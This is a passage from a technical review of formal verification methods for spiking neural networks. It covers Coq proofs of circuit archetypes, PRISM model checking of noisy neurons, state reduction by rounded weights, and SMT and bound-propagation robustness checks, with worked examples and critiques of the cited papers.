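Bahrami and colleagues describe each archetype in Coq by a list of conditions on a circuit of LIF neurons, such as "exactly two neurons" or "this weight is negative". They define all seven archetypes and prove a representative property for six, all except plain inhibition. The 2022 article reports a Coq proof for plain inhibition in the group's older library.

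One example is the proof of the delayer property: if a one-input neuron starts from rest and its weight w is at least its threshold τ, it outputs a 0 followed by an exact copy of its input. The proof is by induction on the length of the input.

- **Empty input.** The neuron has done nothing yet, and its output is the single 0 with which every neuron starts. The claim holds.
- **One more input value.** Suppose the claim holds for some input, and a further value arrives. If the new value is 1, the potential is w plus whatever remains of the old potential. The remainder can't be negative, because the neuron starts at zero and its only weight is positive. So the potential is at least w, which is at least τ, and the neuron fires. If the new value is 0, the potential is either zero, after a reset, or a fraction of an old potential that was already below τ. The neuron stays silent. In both cases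 it adds to its output exactly the value it received.

The claim therefore holds for every finite input. A second induction, along the chain, extends the result to any number of neurons in series. The first neuron repeats the input one step late, and each later neuron adds one more step of delay.

The Coq theorems below all assume that the circuit starts from rest.

| Component | Condition on the input | Condition on the weights | Proved behaviour |
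|---|---|---|---|
| One-input neuron | Any | w ≥ τ | Repeats the input one step late |
| One-input neuron | Any | w < τ | Never fires at two consecutive steps |
| One-input neuron | Any | None | Never emits more spikes than it receives |
| Neuron with any number of inputs | Any | No weight is positive | Never fires |
| Series, with one or all outputs observed | Any | Every w ≥ τ | Neuron number k repeats the input k steps late |
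| Parallel composition | Any | Every w ≥ τ | The first neuron repeats the input one step late, the others two steps late |
| Positive loop | No spikes | Every w ≥ τ | Both neurons stay silent |
| Positive loop | Exactly one spike | Every w ≥ τ | The neurons fire alternately for ever |
| Positive loop | The first two spikes are consecutive; anything may follow | Every w ≥ τ | Both neurons end up firing at every step |
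| Negative loop | A spike at every step | Both excitatory weights reach their thresholds; s ≥ 0 and (1 + r)·s < τ | The activator repeats 1100, and the inhibitor follows one step later |
| Contralateral inhibition of two neurons | A spike at every step to both | One neuron reaches its threshold even under inhibition; the other reaches it only without inhibition | The favoured neuron fires at every step; the other fires once and then stays silent |

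In the row for the negative loop, s is the sum of the activator's external weight and its negative weight from the inhibitor, and r and τ are the activator's leak factor and threshold. The inhibitor fires for two steps in a row, which takes the activator's potential to s and then to s + r·s. Both values must be below τ, or the activator would fire too early. The condition s ≥ 0 ensures that no negative potential remains to delay the next firing.

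This last condition affects the firing pattern. If the activator has a threshold and external weight of 0.6, a leak factor of 0.5 and an inhibitory weight of −1, s is −0.4. The negative potential delays the activator's next spike by one step, so it repeats 11000 instead of 1100.

The theorem also requires constant input. With an inhibitory weight of −0.6, the same loop meets every condition on the weights and oscillates as proved when the input is constant. If a spike arrives only at every other step, the theorem doesn't apply, and the activator repeats the pattern 1000.

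The theorem on contralateral inhibition requires the losing neuron's external weight and the inhibition to add up to zero or less, so the weights determine the winner in advance. The theorem doesn't cover the case where the neuron with the stronger input wins, which is what a designer would want from a circuit that chooses between options.

For the positive loop, the theorems cover only no spikes, one spike, or two consecutive spikes at the start. By the model's equations, the neurons keep alternating if the two spikes are two steps apart, but both end up firing at every step if the spikes are three steps apart. A spike that arrives one step late can therefore change the loop's permanent state. The theorems also depend on the loop starting from rest, because a single spike left over from earlier activity would circulate for ever, even without new input. Such leftovers occur in practice, as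 in Dikmen's speech classifier.

### What the results cover, and what they cost

Bahrami and colleagues write that model checkers do not handle inputs of arbitrary length. This is too strong for Kind2, because a successful proof by k-induction covers runs of every length, and the 2016 team checked most of their properties for all possible inputs. A Kind2 proof is instead limited to a fixed number of neurons and to the value or range of values the user chooses for each parameter. The Coq theorem about series holds for every chain length and for all weights that meet its condition. A designer who changes a weight has to run Kind2 again if the new value is outside the chosen range, but can check a Coq theorem's conditions with a few additions and multiplications.

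De Maria and colleagues estimated in 2022 that one person needed about two full-time weeks for each of these general proofs, though the delayer property took about a month and the limit on the number of output spikes about a week. The finished file had more than 1,200 lines, about a fifth of which defined the model, and Coq could load and check it in 21 seconds. Because the proofs take so long to write, they recommend testing a property with a model checker first, using any counterexamples to correct the model, and moving to Coq only once the important cases hold.

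Proofs are needed for each property rather than for each neuron. Bahrami's team proved that a neuron inside a circuit behaves like the same neuron on its own, provided that its inputs include what the other neurons sent at the previous step. The delayer theorem holds for any input, so it covers every one-input delayer in any circuit. The negative loop theorem is harder to reuse because something upstream has to supply a spike at every step. A circuit that couples two archetypes may also behave in a way that neither does alone, and that behavior needs its own proof.

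## What can be proved when neurons fire at random?

The proofs described so far concern neurons that always respond to the same input in the same way. Living neurons are less regular, because the channels in their membranes open and close at random and their synapses sometimes fail to pass on a spike. Noise has a similar effect on the analog neurons of a mixed-signal chip. A statement such as "neuron 2 falls silent" then holds with some probability, which a model checker can compute for small circuits. The models grow so fast that researchers look for ways to shrink them, but a result about a shrunken model may not hold for the original circuit.

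### From a noisy neuron to a Markov chain

A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) is a model that moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities at each step. *A Model-checking Approach to Reduce Spiking Neural Networks* (De Maria, Gaffé and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state neuron. When inactive, the neuron fires with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays inactive. After firing, it always becomes inactive again.

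A Markov chain's next transition depends only on its current state, so the state must include everything about the past that affects that transition. For a LIF neuron, the state includes at least the membrane potential and whether the neuron has just fired. Yao and colleagues divide the difference between potential and threshold into bands and assign each band a firing probability, which rises from 0 far below the threshold to 1 far above it.

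Suppose neuron B fires at random. Multiplying its weight and threshold by 100, to keep to whole numbers, gives a weight of 60 and a threshold of 100, and the leak factor is still 0.5. The neuron never fires at potentials below 80, fires with probability 0.3 from 80 to 99 and 0.7 from 100 to 119, and always fires from 120 upwards. If a spike arrives at every step, its potential is 60, 90, 105 and then 112 until it fires. The first output spike comes at step 2 with probability 0.30, at step 3 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and at step 4 with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.147. The deterministic neuron B always fires at step 3.

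Neuron B therefore loses the property proved earlier, that it stays silent for at least two steps after a spike. A refractory period can restore this property. In the model of Yao and colleagues, a neuron that has fired enters an absolute refractory period, during which its potential stays at zero and it can't fire. In the relative refractory period that follows, the usual firing probability is multiplied by a factor α. With α = 0.08, the value in their simulator code, a probability of 0.7 drops to 0.056. If the absolute period lasts two steps, B is certain to stay silent for those steps, whatever the weight.

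The state must now also record which period the neuron is in and how many steps of it remain. Yao and colleagues write this model as a program for PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour. Each neuron is a module with its own variables and a list of commands. Each command pairs a condition, such as "the potential lies in this band", with the probabilities of the possible next values. Small transfer modules between the neurons store each spike until the receiving neuron has read it, because the sender might otherwise reset first.

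The user lists the neurons, connections and weights in a text file, and the tool uses it to generate both the PRISM program and a matching model for the simulator Nengo.

### Properties with probabilities

PRISM accepts properties written in Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL), which adds probabilities to temporal operators such as F (eventually) and G (always). According to PRISM's manual page *The P operator*, P≥0.98 [φ] is true if φ holds with probability at least 0.98, and P=? [φ] returns that probability. The operator X refers to the next step, and a bound on an operator, as in F≤3, limits how long an event may take. PRISM can also compute expected totals, such as the expected number of spikes.

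The two-state neuron is simple enough to work out these values by hand, starting from the inactive state.

| Formula | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P=? [X (y=1)] | The neuron fires at the next step | 0.5 |
| P=? [F≤3 (y=1)] | It fires within three steps | 0.875 |
| P≥1 [F (y=1)] | It eventually fires, with probability 1 | True |
| P=? [G (y=0)] | It never fires | 0 |
| R{"y"}=? [C≤100] | Expected number of spikes in 100 steps | About 33 |

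Probability 1 is slightly weaker than certainty. The two-state neuron could stay inactive forever, just as a coin could land tails forever, but such a run has probability zero.

The statement "neuron 2 falls silent with probability 1" is written P≥1 [F G (y₂=0)], where F G (y₂=0) means that from some step onwards neuron 2 never fires. Basic PCTL doesn't allow F directly in front of G inside one P, but PRISM supports a richer logic that does.

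### Seven properties and their results

Yao and colleagues checked seven properties, P1 to P7, on a laptop. P1 to P3 concern a single neuron under constant input. P4 and P5 concern contralateral inhibition between two neurons under constant input. P6 and P7 concern a convergent circuit, in which neurons 1 and 2 receive constant input and excite neuron 3.

| Property | Meaning | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
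| P1 | Every spike leads straight into the absolute refractory period | True | 45 ms |
| P2 | The relative refractory period follows the absolute one at full length | True | 19 ms |
| P3 | If the potential is in a given band, the neuron fires next | 0.5 | 9 ms |
| P4 | Neuron 2 eventually stays silent while neuron 1 keeps firing | 1.0 | 372 ms |
| P5 | Neuron 2 is silent at every step after step 100 | True | 165 ms |
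| P6 | If neuron 2 never fires and neuron 1 fires at least once, neuron 3 eventually fires | True | 9 ms |
| P7 | If neurons 1 and 2 never fire at the same step, neuron 3 never fires | True | 1 ms |

P1 to P3 check that the PRISM program follows the neuron's definition. P3 is flawed as printed because its formula contains no "always", so PRISM evaluates it only from the model's initial state unless the user adds a filter. The initial potential is at rest, presumably outside the band, so the "if" part would be false and the answer should be 1. The reported 0.5 is the chance of firing from a state inside the band, which is what the check was meant to confirm.

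The probability of 1 for P4 means that the circuit's parameters fix the winner in advance, as they do in the Coq theorem about the same archetype. If the two neurons were identical, each would be equally likely to win, and neuron 1 would win with a probability of at most 0.5.

P4 and P5 also depend on the firing probability being exactly zero far below the threshold. In a finite Markov chain, an event that has the same positive chance at every step will eventually happen, however small that chance is. So neuron 2 can stay silent for good only if its firing probability drops to zero and remains there. If noise instead gave it a one-in-a-million chance of firing at every one-millisecond step, it would fire about once every 17 minutes on average, and the probability in P4 would fall from 1 to 0. A time-limited property would barely change, since the neuron would still stay silent for the next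 second with probability 0.999. Time-limited properties are therefore safer to rely on for noisy devices.

### Can the "if" part ever happen?

An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, and verification researchers call such a result vacuous. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* gives the example of a system in which every request is followed by an acknowledgement only because nobody ever makes a request. Researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa observed in 1997 that typically 20 per cent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always indicates a real problem.

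P6 applies only if neuron 2 never fires. But neuron 2 receives a spike at every step, and nothing inhibits it. Its potential therefore rises until it fires or levels off, which leaves two possibilities:

- **The potential reaches a band with a positive firing probability.** Neuron 2 then fires sooner or later with probability 1, and the "if" part of P6 has probability 0. P6 is true whatever neuron 3 does, even if neuron 3 has no connection to the rest of the circuit.
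- **The potential never reaches such a band.** Neuron 2 is then permanently silent, and the circuit behaves like neurons 1 and 3 in series.

In the second case, P6 shows only that one of the spikes reaching neuron 3 eventually has an effect. This is weaker than Yao and colleagues' claim that P6 ensures neuron 3 activates after just one incoming spike. If neuron 1 fires at all under constant input, it keeps firing, so neuron 3 receives repeated spikes.

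P7 has the same problem, and its formula doesn't match its explanation. The printed formula requires that neurons 1 and 2 never fire at the same step, but the text describes a case where one of them never fires at all. If both neurons can fire at random, they will eventually fire together with probability 1, unless their timing prevents it. The "if" part then has probability 0 on either reading, so even a circuit whose third neuron fired constantly would satisfy P7.

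Yao and colleagues don't report whether the "if" parts can occur, and the article doesn't list the circuits' weights. One more query, P=? [(G (y₂=0)) ∧ (F (y₁=1))], would show whether the "if" part of P6 can occur. If the answer is 0, P6 is vacuous.

A more useful test would let the inputs vary and cover a limited period, say the first ten steps. The user could then divide the probability that neuron 1 fires, neuron 2 stays silent and neuron 3 responds by the probability that neuron 1 fires and neuron 2 stays silent. The manual page on the P operator shows the same kind of division for conditional probabilities. If the condition that neuron 1 fires and neuron 2 stays silent can't occur, both probabilities are zero, and the undefined result exposes the mistake. This check will matter more if Yao and colleagues carry out their plan to build contracts between circuits, since a contract is also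 an if-then statement.

### State-space explosion in numbers

All seven checks took less than half a second, but the circuits had at most three neurons. Each neuron in the PRISM program has 1,001 possible potentials, 2 spike values, 3 periods and two countdowns. With countdowns of up to 2 and 5 steps, as in the simulator code, one neuron has 1,001 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 108,108 possible combinations of these values, and two neurons have nearly 12 billion.

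Most combinations never occur, so the model checker needs to consider only the states the circuit can reach. The number of reachable states still grows quickly. De Maria, Gaffé and their co-authors counted them for 13 networks of four neurons without refractory periods, and found between 60,422 and 961,701 per network, with an average of 273,260.

One algorithm uses model checking to remove neurons that hardly affect a network's output. It first removes "wall" neurons, which never fire even under constant input. It then tries removing each remaining intermediate neuron, and keeps the change if the output neurons' spike counts over 100 steps and the probability of a user-chosen property both stay almost the same. Removing one neuron from each of the 13 networks cut the average number of states by a factor of 19.6, to 13,946. The output neuron's average spike count fell slightly, from 7.77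 to 7.72.

The smaller network can't always safely replace the original. The algorithm compares the two only under constant input, so it can remove a neuron that matters for other inputs. The test for wall neurons also switches on all of a neuron's inputs, including the inhibitory ones. A neuron with one excitatory input of weight 1 and one inhibitory input of weight −1 then has a potential of 0 and may seem unable to fire, although it might fire when the excitatory spike arrives alone. The second stage has to check the complete network before it removes anything, so it doesn't help when that network is too large to check.

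### CogSpike: fewer states through rounded weights

CogSpike, a tool by Zandian Jazi and colleagues, keeps every neuron and simplifies the numbers instead. It combines a graphical editor, a simulator and a PRISM model generator.

Model checkers can safely merge states that have the same firing probabilities and lead to equivalent states under every input. A proof about the merged model then also holds for the original. Zandian Jazi and colleagues argue that in spiking networks, a simple version of this merging would discard the differences between weights. They therefore round the weights to a few levels, which preserves the distinction between strong and weak connections. But rounding changes the network, so a proof about the rounded model does not automatically hold for the original.

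The original weights are whole numbers from −100 to 100. The user chooses a number W, and CogSpike divides the range into steps of 100/W. For a weight w, a threshold T and a leak factor r, the rules are:

- **Weight:** w·W/100, rounded to the nearest whole number. With W = 3, 100 becomes 3, 67 becomes 2, 33 becomes 1 and −50 becomes −2.
- **Threshold:** T·W/100, rounded up. With W = 3, a threshold of 100 becomes 3 and a threshold of 80 also becomes 3.
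- **Potential:** r times the old potential, rounded down, plus the rounded weights of the inputs that have just spiked.

Zandian Jazi and colleagues write that rounding the threshold up makes the new neuron at least as hard to fire as the original. That holds for the threshold taken alone, but a weight can round up too. Neuron B's weight of 60 becomes 2 and its threshold of 100 becomes 3. Under constant input, its potential is 2 at the first step and 1 + 2 = 3 at the second, so the rounded neuron fires at every second step instead of every third. (This example and the ones below use CogSpike's deterministic setting, in which a neuron fires exactly when it reaches the threshold, unless they mention graded firing.)

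### How far apart can the two neurons be?

A theorem in the article limits the disagreement for a single step. Let S be the sum of the weights whose inputs have just spiked, and let m be the number of inputs. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a unit on the new scale, so it moves the sum by at most m/2 units. It also raises the threshold by less than one unit. One unit corresponds to 100/W on the original scale, which gives two guarantees:

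- If S − T ≥ 100·(m/2 + 1)/W, the rounded neuron fires.
- If T − S > 100·m/(2W), the rounded neuron stays silent.

The article calls the range between these limits a grey zone, where the rounded neuron may give the wrong answer. For a threshold of 100, the limits are as follows.

| Number of inputs | W | Silence guaranteed if S is below | Firing guaranteed if S is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 83.3 | 150 |
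| 2 | 3 | 66.7 | 166.7 |
| 10 | 3 | −66.7 | 300 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 120 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 160 |

With a single input and W = 3, the guarantee of firing never applies at this threshold, because no weight exceeds 100. With ten inputs, even a total of zero falls in the range where neither firing nor silence is guaranteed.

The theorem accounts only for current inputs, not for potential left over from earlier steps. Take a neuron with weight 33, threshold 100, leak factor 0.9 and constant input. Its potential runs 33, 62.7, 89.4, 113.5, and it fires at the fourth step. With W = 3, the weight becomes 1 and the threshold becomes 3. At each step, 0.9 × 1 rounds down to 0 and the input adds 1, so the potential stays at 1 and the neuron never fires. Yet the article lists regular firing under constant input among the properties that rounding preserves, and this neuron meets the article's condition for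 it, since 1 > 3 × (1 − 0.9).

### Proofs that fail for the original network

Zandian Jazi and colleagues openly give two examples of single-step errors at W = 3.

| Neuron | Original | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| One input of weight 80, threshold 80 | 80 ≥ 80: fires | 2 < 3: silent |
| Two inputs of weight 50, threshold 120 | 100 < 120: silent | 2 + 2 ≥ 4: fires |

Because of the first error, a property proved of the rounded circuit can be false of the original. Suppose two neurons in series each have a weight of 80 and a threshold of 80, and the first receives a single spike. In the original circuit, the first neuron fires and makes the second fire. In the rounded circuit, the first neuron's potential reaches only 2 and then leaks away, so neither neuron ever fires. PRISM would correctly report that P≥1 [G (y₂=0)] is true of the rounded circuit, although the output neuron is certain to fire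 in the original.

If the second neuron triggered a dose from a pump, the designer would have a formal proof that the pump never doses, but it would dose at the first spike. Graded firing would make the error less obvious without removing it. If each rounded neuron had a 50 per cent chance of passing the spike on, the model would give the output spike a probability of 0.25 instead of 1.

The second error is the opposite one, in which the rounded model fires but the original neuron does not. Suppose an alarm neuron has a threshold of 120 and receives spikes of weight 50 from each of two sensors. The rounded model fires when both sensors spike once at the same time, so a designer could prove that the alarm sounds even though the original neuron would not fire. Rounding at W = 3 is therefore unsound both for properties that require firing and for properties that forbid it.

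A larger W helps. With W = 10, the rounded neurons in both examples behave correctly, and neuron B fires at every third step. The neuron with weight 33 now fires too, but at every fifth step instead of every fourth. The first error returns, however, if the weight and threshold are both 84, because the weight becomes 8 and the threshold 9. At W = 100, rounding leaves every weight unchanged and saves nothing.

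The theorem gives a way to choose W for a single step. A neuron that exceeds its threshold by a margin γ will still fire after rounding if W ≥ 100·(m/2 + 1)/γ. For a neuron with one input and a margin of 20, the rule requires W to be at least 8. When the margin is zero, as in the series above, the rule gives no value. A designer can also simulate the circuit with its exact weights. In the pump example, simulating a single input spike would expose the error.

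### Does the guarantee of silence hold?

Zandian Jazi and colleagues present a second theorem as an exact guarantee, with no grey zone. Under this theorem, a rounded neuron whose potential is below its threshold will never fire if no further input arrives. They argue that the potential can only fall, so it never reaches the threshold.

That argument works if a neuron can fire only at or above its threshold. But the article also describes a graded response below the threshold, with a firing probability for each level. A neuron with a potential of 2 and a threshold of 3 may then fire once while its potential leaks away. In that case, it may no longer be true that the neuron never fires, but it still eventually falls silent with probability 1. Its potential is a whole number that falls at every step, so it soon reaches zero, where the firing probability is zero. If the neuron fires before then,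 its potential resets to zero immediately, so it can fire at most once.

Even the weaker result requires the input to stop. The article applies the theorem to the losing neuron in a competition, but in contralateral inhibition the loser keeps receiving input. Suppose two excitatory inputs of weight 50 and an inhibitory input of weight −100 all spike at every step. In the original neuron, they cancel out and the potential stays at 0. With W = 3, the weights are rounded to 2, 2 and −3, which sum to 1, so the potential stays at 1. If a neuron can fire at a potential of 1, the rounded neuron will fire repeatedly, while the original never fires.

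### How much does rounding save?

Zandian Jazi and colleagues generated 63 PRISM models from seven small circuits and counted the reachable states. For neurons in a chain, the counts were:

| Neurons | Exact weights, with refractory periods | Exact weights, no refractory periods | Rounded weights, W = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 246 | 23 | 11 |
| 3 | 13,180 | 275 | 28 |
| 4 | 362,289 | 6,917 | 88 |

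Going from one neuron to four multiplies the number of states by about 20,000 in the full model, but by only about 15 in the rounded model. At four neurons, the full model has more than 4,000 times as many states as the rounded one. The rounded models apparently also leave out refractory periods, since the article's size formula for them contains none. If so, dropping the refractory periods reduces the number of states by a factor of 52, to 6,917, and rounding reduces it by a further factor of 79, to 88.

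The article predicts a much larger reduction, by a factor of about 17.3 per neuron and so about 89,500 for four. This prediction counts every combination of values, whereas the table counts only reachable states. Without refractory periods, the formula allows 242 combinations per neuron, or about 3.4 billion for four, but the exact model reaches only 6,917 states. Rounding therefore mostly eliminates combinations that would never have occurred.

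The prediction also seems to contain an error. A chain neuron with threshold 100 and weight 80 has a rounded threshold of 3 and a rounded weight of 2, so the article's formula gives 2 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 12 states. The article gives 14, which is the result for a rounded weight of 3. Using 12 would raise the predicted saving to about 20 times per neuron, even further from the measured saving.

The article is also inconsistent about the fork, a circuit in which one neuron feeds two others. The text gives it 275 states without refractory periods, but the results table lists 83 and gives 275 for the chain of three neurons. Either number supports the article's point that splitting a signal takes more states than merging two, since the three-neuron convergent circuit has only 20.

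In practice, memory limited which networks PRISM could verify. The full model of a five-neuron diamond, in which a signal splits and comes together again, exceeded the 2-gigabyte memory limit, whereas the rounded model had 98 states. Zandian Jazi and colleagues used such results to estimate the largest networks that PRISM could verify within that limit.

| Model | Chain (estimate) | Diamond (estimate) |
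|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, no refractory periods | 5–6 neurons | 4 neurons |
| Exact weights, with refractory periods | 4 neurons | Fewer than 4 |
| Rounded weights, no refractory periods | More than 10 neurons | 7–8 neurons |
| Rounded weights, with refractory periods | 8 neurons | 5–6 neurons |

These estimates are rough. The estimated limit for exact weights and no refractory periods is four neurons, but a five-neuron diamond of that kind had only 1,511 states in the table of state counts. A larger W would lower the limits for rounded models. By the article's formula, raising W to 10 increases a chain neuron's possible states from 12 to 38, which gives four neurons about 100 times as many combinations.

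## What can be proved about a trained spiking network?

The model checker PRISM runs out of memory at around ten spiking neurons, and a network that reads handwritten digits usually needs more. Proofs about trained networks concern only their inputs and outputs, and researchers have pursued two kinds. A robustness proof shows that the network f gives the same label to one recorded input x and to every input x′ within a stated distance of it, so f(x′) = f(x). An output-range proof shows that a controller's output stays between two limits for every input in a stated region.

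A robustness proof shows that a network gives the same label to every input close to one recording, whether or not that label is right. If the network mistakes a 4 for a 9, the proof may establish that it makes the same mistake on every similar image. A designer needs a new proof for each recording.

### Networks as sets of constraints

*SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) encodes the whole problem for the SMT solver Z3. For each neuron and each step, such an encoding has a number for the potential and a yes-or-no variable for the spike, linked by the neuron's equations. Once the solver has fixed every spike variable, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and those are easy to solve. Finding the right spike values is hard because a network of 100 neurons running for 10 steps has 1,000 spike variables, with about 10^301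 possible combinations.

The user then adds a limit on the disturbance and the requirement that the label changes. In the 2023 study, a disturbance could flip at most Δ entries of the input spike train between 0 and 1. If no solution exists, the network is robust for that spike train. Banerjee and colleagues demonstrated this on two standard data sets, IRIS (flower measurements) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

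With a rate code, a proof about one spike train does not cover every train the same image can produce. The code usually turns an image into spikes at random, so encoding the image again gives a different train that needs its own proof.

Seong and colleagues later tested the limits of this approach by comparing the 2023 encoding with their own encoding for time-to-first-spike networks. They used 14 images from each of two data sets, five time steps and the smallest possible disturbance, which was one flipped spike for the rate code and one spike shifted by one step for the timing code.

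| Images | Hidden neurons | Code | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided | Mean time per robustness proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | Rate | 0 | 14 | 0 | – |
| Digits | 10 | First spike | 11 | 3 | 0 | 2,660 s |
| Digits | 20 | Rate | 0 | 12 | 2 | – |
| Digits | 20 | First spike | 12 | 2 | 0 | 17,000 s |
| Clothing | 10 | Rate | 0 | 1 | 13 | – |
| Clothing | 10 | First spike | 3 | 11 | 0 | 3,074 s |
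| Clothing | 20 | Rate | 0 | 1 | 13 | – |
| Clothing | 20 | First spike | 5 | 9 | 0 | 14,000 s |

In 56 attempts on rate-coded networks, the solver produced no robustness proofs. It found counterexamples in 28 attempts and stopped without an answer in the other 28. With seven or more time steps, it reached no verdict on the digits within about 250,000 seconds (almost three days).

### One spike per neuron

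The timing code does better partly because it gives the solver fewer possibilities to check. Seong and colleagues use neurons without a leak and count only each neuron's first spike. A neuron's potential is then the sum of the weights of all inputs that have fired so far, and the neuron fires one step after this sum first reaches the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 1 and two inputs of weight 0.6 fire at steps 2 and 4, the potential reaches 1.2 at step 4 and the neuron fires at step 5. Delaying the later input by one step delays the output by one step. The output neuron that fires first determines the label, and a tie counts as a failure.

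With 20 hidden neurons, 10 output neurons and 5 steps, the 2023 encoding has 150 yes-or-no variables, or about 10^45 combinations. In the new encoding, each neuron has at most five possible firing times, so there are at most 5^30 combinations, or about 10^21. This result holds for these leak-free neurons and would have to be established again for LIF neurons.

Even so, the solver was a poor choice for this problem. Seong and colleagues also wrote a program that runs the network on every permitted input. It took 0.17 seconds, while the solver took 17,000, about 100,000 times as long. Testing every permitted input is itself a proof, and it is fast here because such a small disturbance allows few inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if each drives one input neuron, there are at most 1,568 ways to shift one spike by one step. A rate-coded version with five steps has only 3,920 spikes to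 flip.

It also scales to larger networks. With 512 hidden neurons and 256 time steps, the program proved all 14 digit images robust against a shift of one step in about 5 seconds each. A total shift of two steps took 29 minutes per image. The number of inputs explains the jump, since two steps can be spent in up to 1.2 million ways. Three steps can be spent in up to 640 million, which at the same speed would take more than ten days per image. (As printed, the program lists only shifts that use up the whole limit, so a run with a limit of two needs to be paired with a run with a limit of one.)

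These shifts are small, and their relative size depends on how many steps the network runs. One step is a fifth of a 5-step window but only 1/256 of a 256-step window. Seong and colleagues found 11 of 14 images robust with 64 steps, 13 with 128 and all 14 with 192 or more. The increase may only reflect that a one-step shift is a smaller disturbance in a longer window.

### Networks that send only changes

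*Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks* (Das, 2025), a master's dissertation, extends SMT encoding to another kind of unit. A sigma-delta neuron rounds its value and transmits only the change since the previous step. If the value runs 3, 3, 5, the changes are 3, 0, 2, and the receiving neuron adds them up to recover the value. Steady signals need no transmission, which suits video. The messages are whole numbers of any size, so the LIF equations don't describe these neurons.

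The network reads a window of several frames, assigns a label to each, and takes a majority vote. Das limits how many frames a disturbance touches, how many values it changes in each, and by how much. The test data are sequences of MNIST digits in which each image resembles the one before. The networks label 92 to 95 per cent of sequences correctly. Each check covered ten sequences, with a time limit of one hour per sequence.

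The table shows some of the results when whole frames drop out. The third column gives the rounded number of frames.

| Frames in window | Stated share dropped | Frames dropped | Robust | Not robust | Undecided | Mean time when decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 21 s |
| 4 | 20% | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 24 s |
| 4 | 40% | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 24 s |
| 8 | 40% | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 265 s |
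| 16 | 40% | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 342 s |
| 32 | 20% | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 542 s |
| 32 | 40% | 13 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3,097 s |

The ten "robust" verdicts in the first row prove nothing of interest because they concern undisturbed sequences. Ten per cent of four frames is 0.4 of a frame, which Das's program rounds to zero. The same rounding affects a later experiment, where all sixteen settings that nominally disturb 10 per cent of a four-frame window yield ten robust verdicts in about 221 seconds.

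The solver finds fewer counterexamples as the window grows, and Das concludes from this that networks become more robust. At 32 frames, however, much of the decrease is due to the time limit. With 40 per cent of the frames dropped, the solver proved no sequence robust and left eight undecided. When Das also limited the number of pixels and the size of each change, every check on 16 or 32 frames timed out.

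Longer windows need not be so hard to verify. The changes a sigma-delta neuron sends always add up to its current value, so in the version Das verifies, the label of a frame depends only on that frame and its position in the window. A verifier could therefore work out the possible labels of each frame separately and then check whether enough of them could flip to change the vote. The effort would grow in proportion to the number of frames. This shortcut fails for sigma-delta neurons that ignore changes below a threshold, because small differences then carry over from frame to frame.

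Das adds upper and lower limits on what each neuron can accumulate, which made the checks up to 3.5 times faster. The formula for these limits is wrong as printed. It obtains the lower limit by multiplying every weight by the smallest possible input, which works only for positive weights. For a weight of −1 and an input between 0 and 1, it gives a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of −1. No number satisfies both, so a solver given these limits would find no counterexamples and would report every network as robust, making the proof worthless. Das's runs with the limits did find counterexamples, as many as the runs without limits wherever both finished, so the program presumably handles negative weights correctly.

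Das also encodes a sigma-delta version of PilotNet, a network that computes a steering angle from a car's camera images, but reports no proved property for it because direct checks often timed out. Das proposes simplifying the network by disconnecting some neurons from their inputs and letting them take any value within known limits. In Das's example, two hidden neurons both copy an input between −2 and 2, and their contributions cancel, so the output is always 0. With one of them disconnected, the output can reach 4. This is still enough to prove that the output stays below 5. If the property were "below 3", the solver would return a false alarm, and the user would have to reconnect the neuron and try again.

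### Bounds instead of exact answers

Bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every potential without using a solver, and passes these limits from step to step and from layer to layer. If the limits on the output neurons guarantee that the correct label wins, the network is robust. The method takes little more computation than a few ordinary runs of the network, but it often returns "unknown".

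Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, adapted two such methods from conventional networks. The simpler one, S-IBP, keeps one interval per neuron and step. It has three rules for what a neuron carries over to the next step, before the leak:

- If the whole interval lies below the threshold, the neuron stays silent and carries over its potential.
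- If the whole interval is at or above the threshold, the neuron fires and carries over 0.
- If the interval straddles the threshold, the neuron may do either, and it carries over something between 0 and the threshold. (If the potential may be negative, the lower limit is that negative value.)

Neuron B (threshold 1, leak factor 0.5, weight 0.6) shows how much the last rule can widen an interval. Suppose a small disturbance leaves its potential somewhere between 0.95 and 1.05, and an input spike arrives at every later step. The carried-over potential lies between 0 and 1, the leak halves it, and the next spike adds 0.6. The new interval runs from 0.6 to 1.1, so its width grows from 0.1 to 0.5 in one step.

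| Step | Potential if B fires at step 1 | Potential if it doesn't | S-IBP interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00–1.05, fires | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.075–1.10, fires | 0.60–1.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60–1.10 |
| 4 | 1.05, fires | 0.90 | 0.60–1.10 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.05, fires | 0.60–1.10 |

The neuron actually has only two possible spike trains over the ten steps, one with four spikes and one with three. S-IBP's interval stays at 0.6 to 1.1, which always straddles the threshold, so the method can only bound the spike count between 0 and 10. This uncertainty carries into the next layer, where each undecided neuron raises the upper limit of a neuron it feeds through a positive weight and lowers the lower limit of one it feeds through a negative weight.

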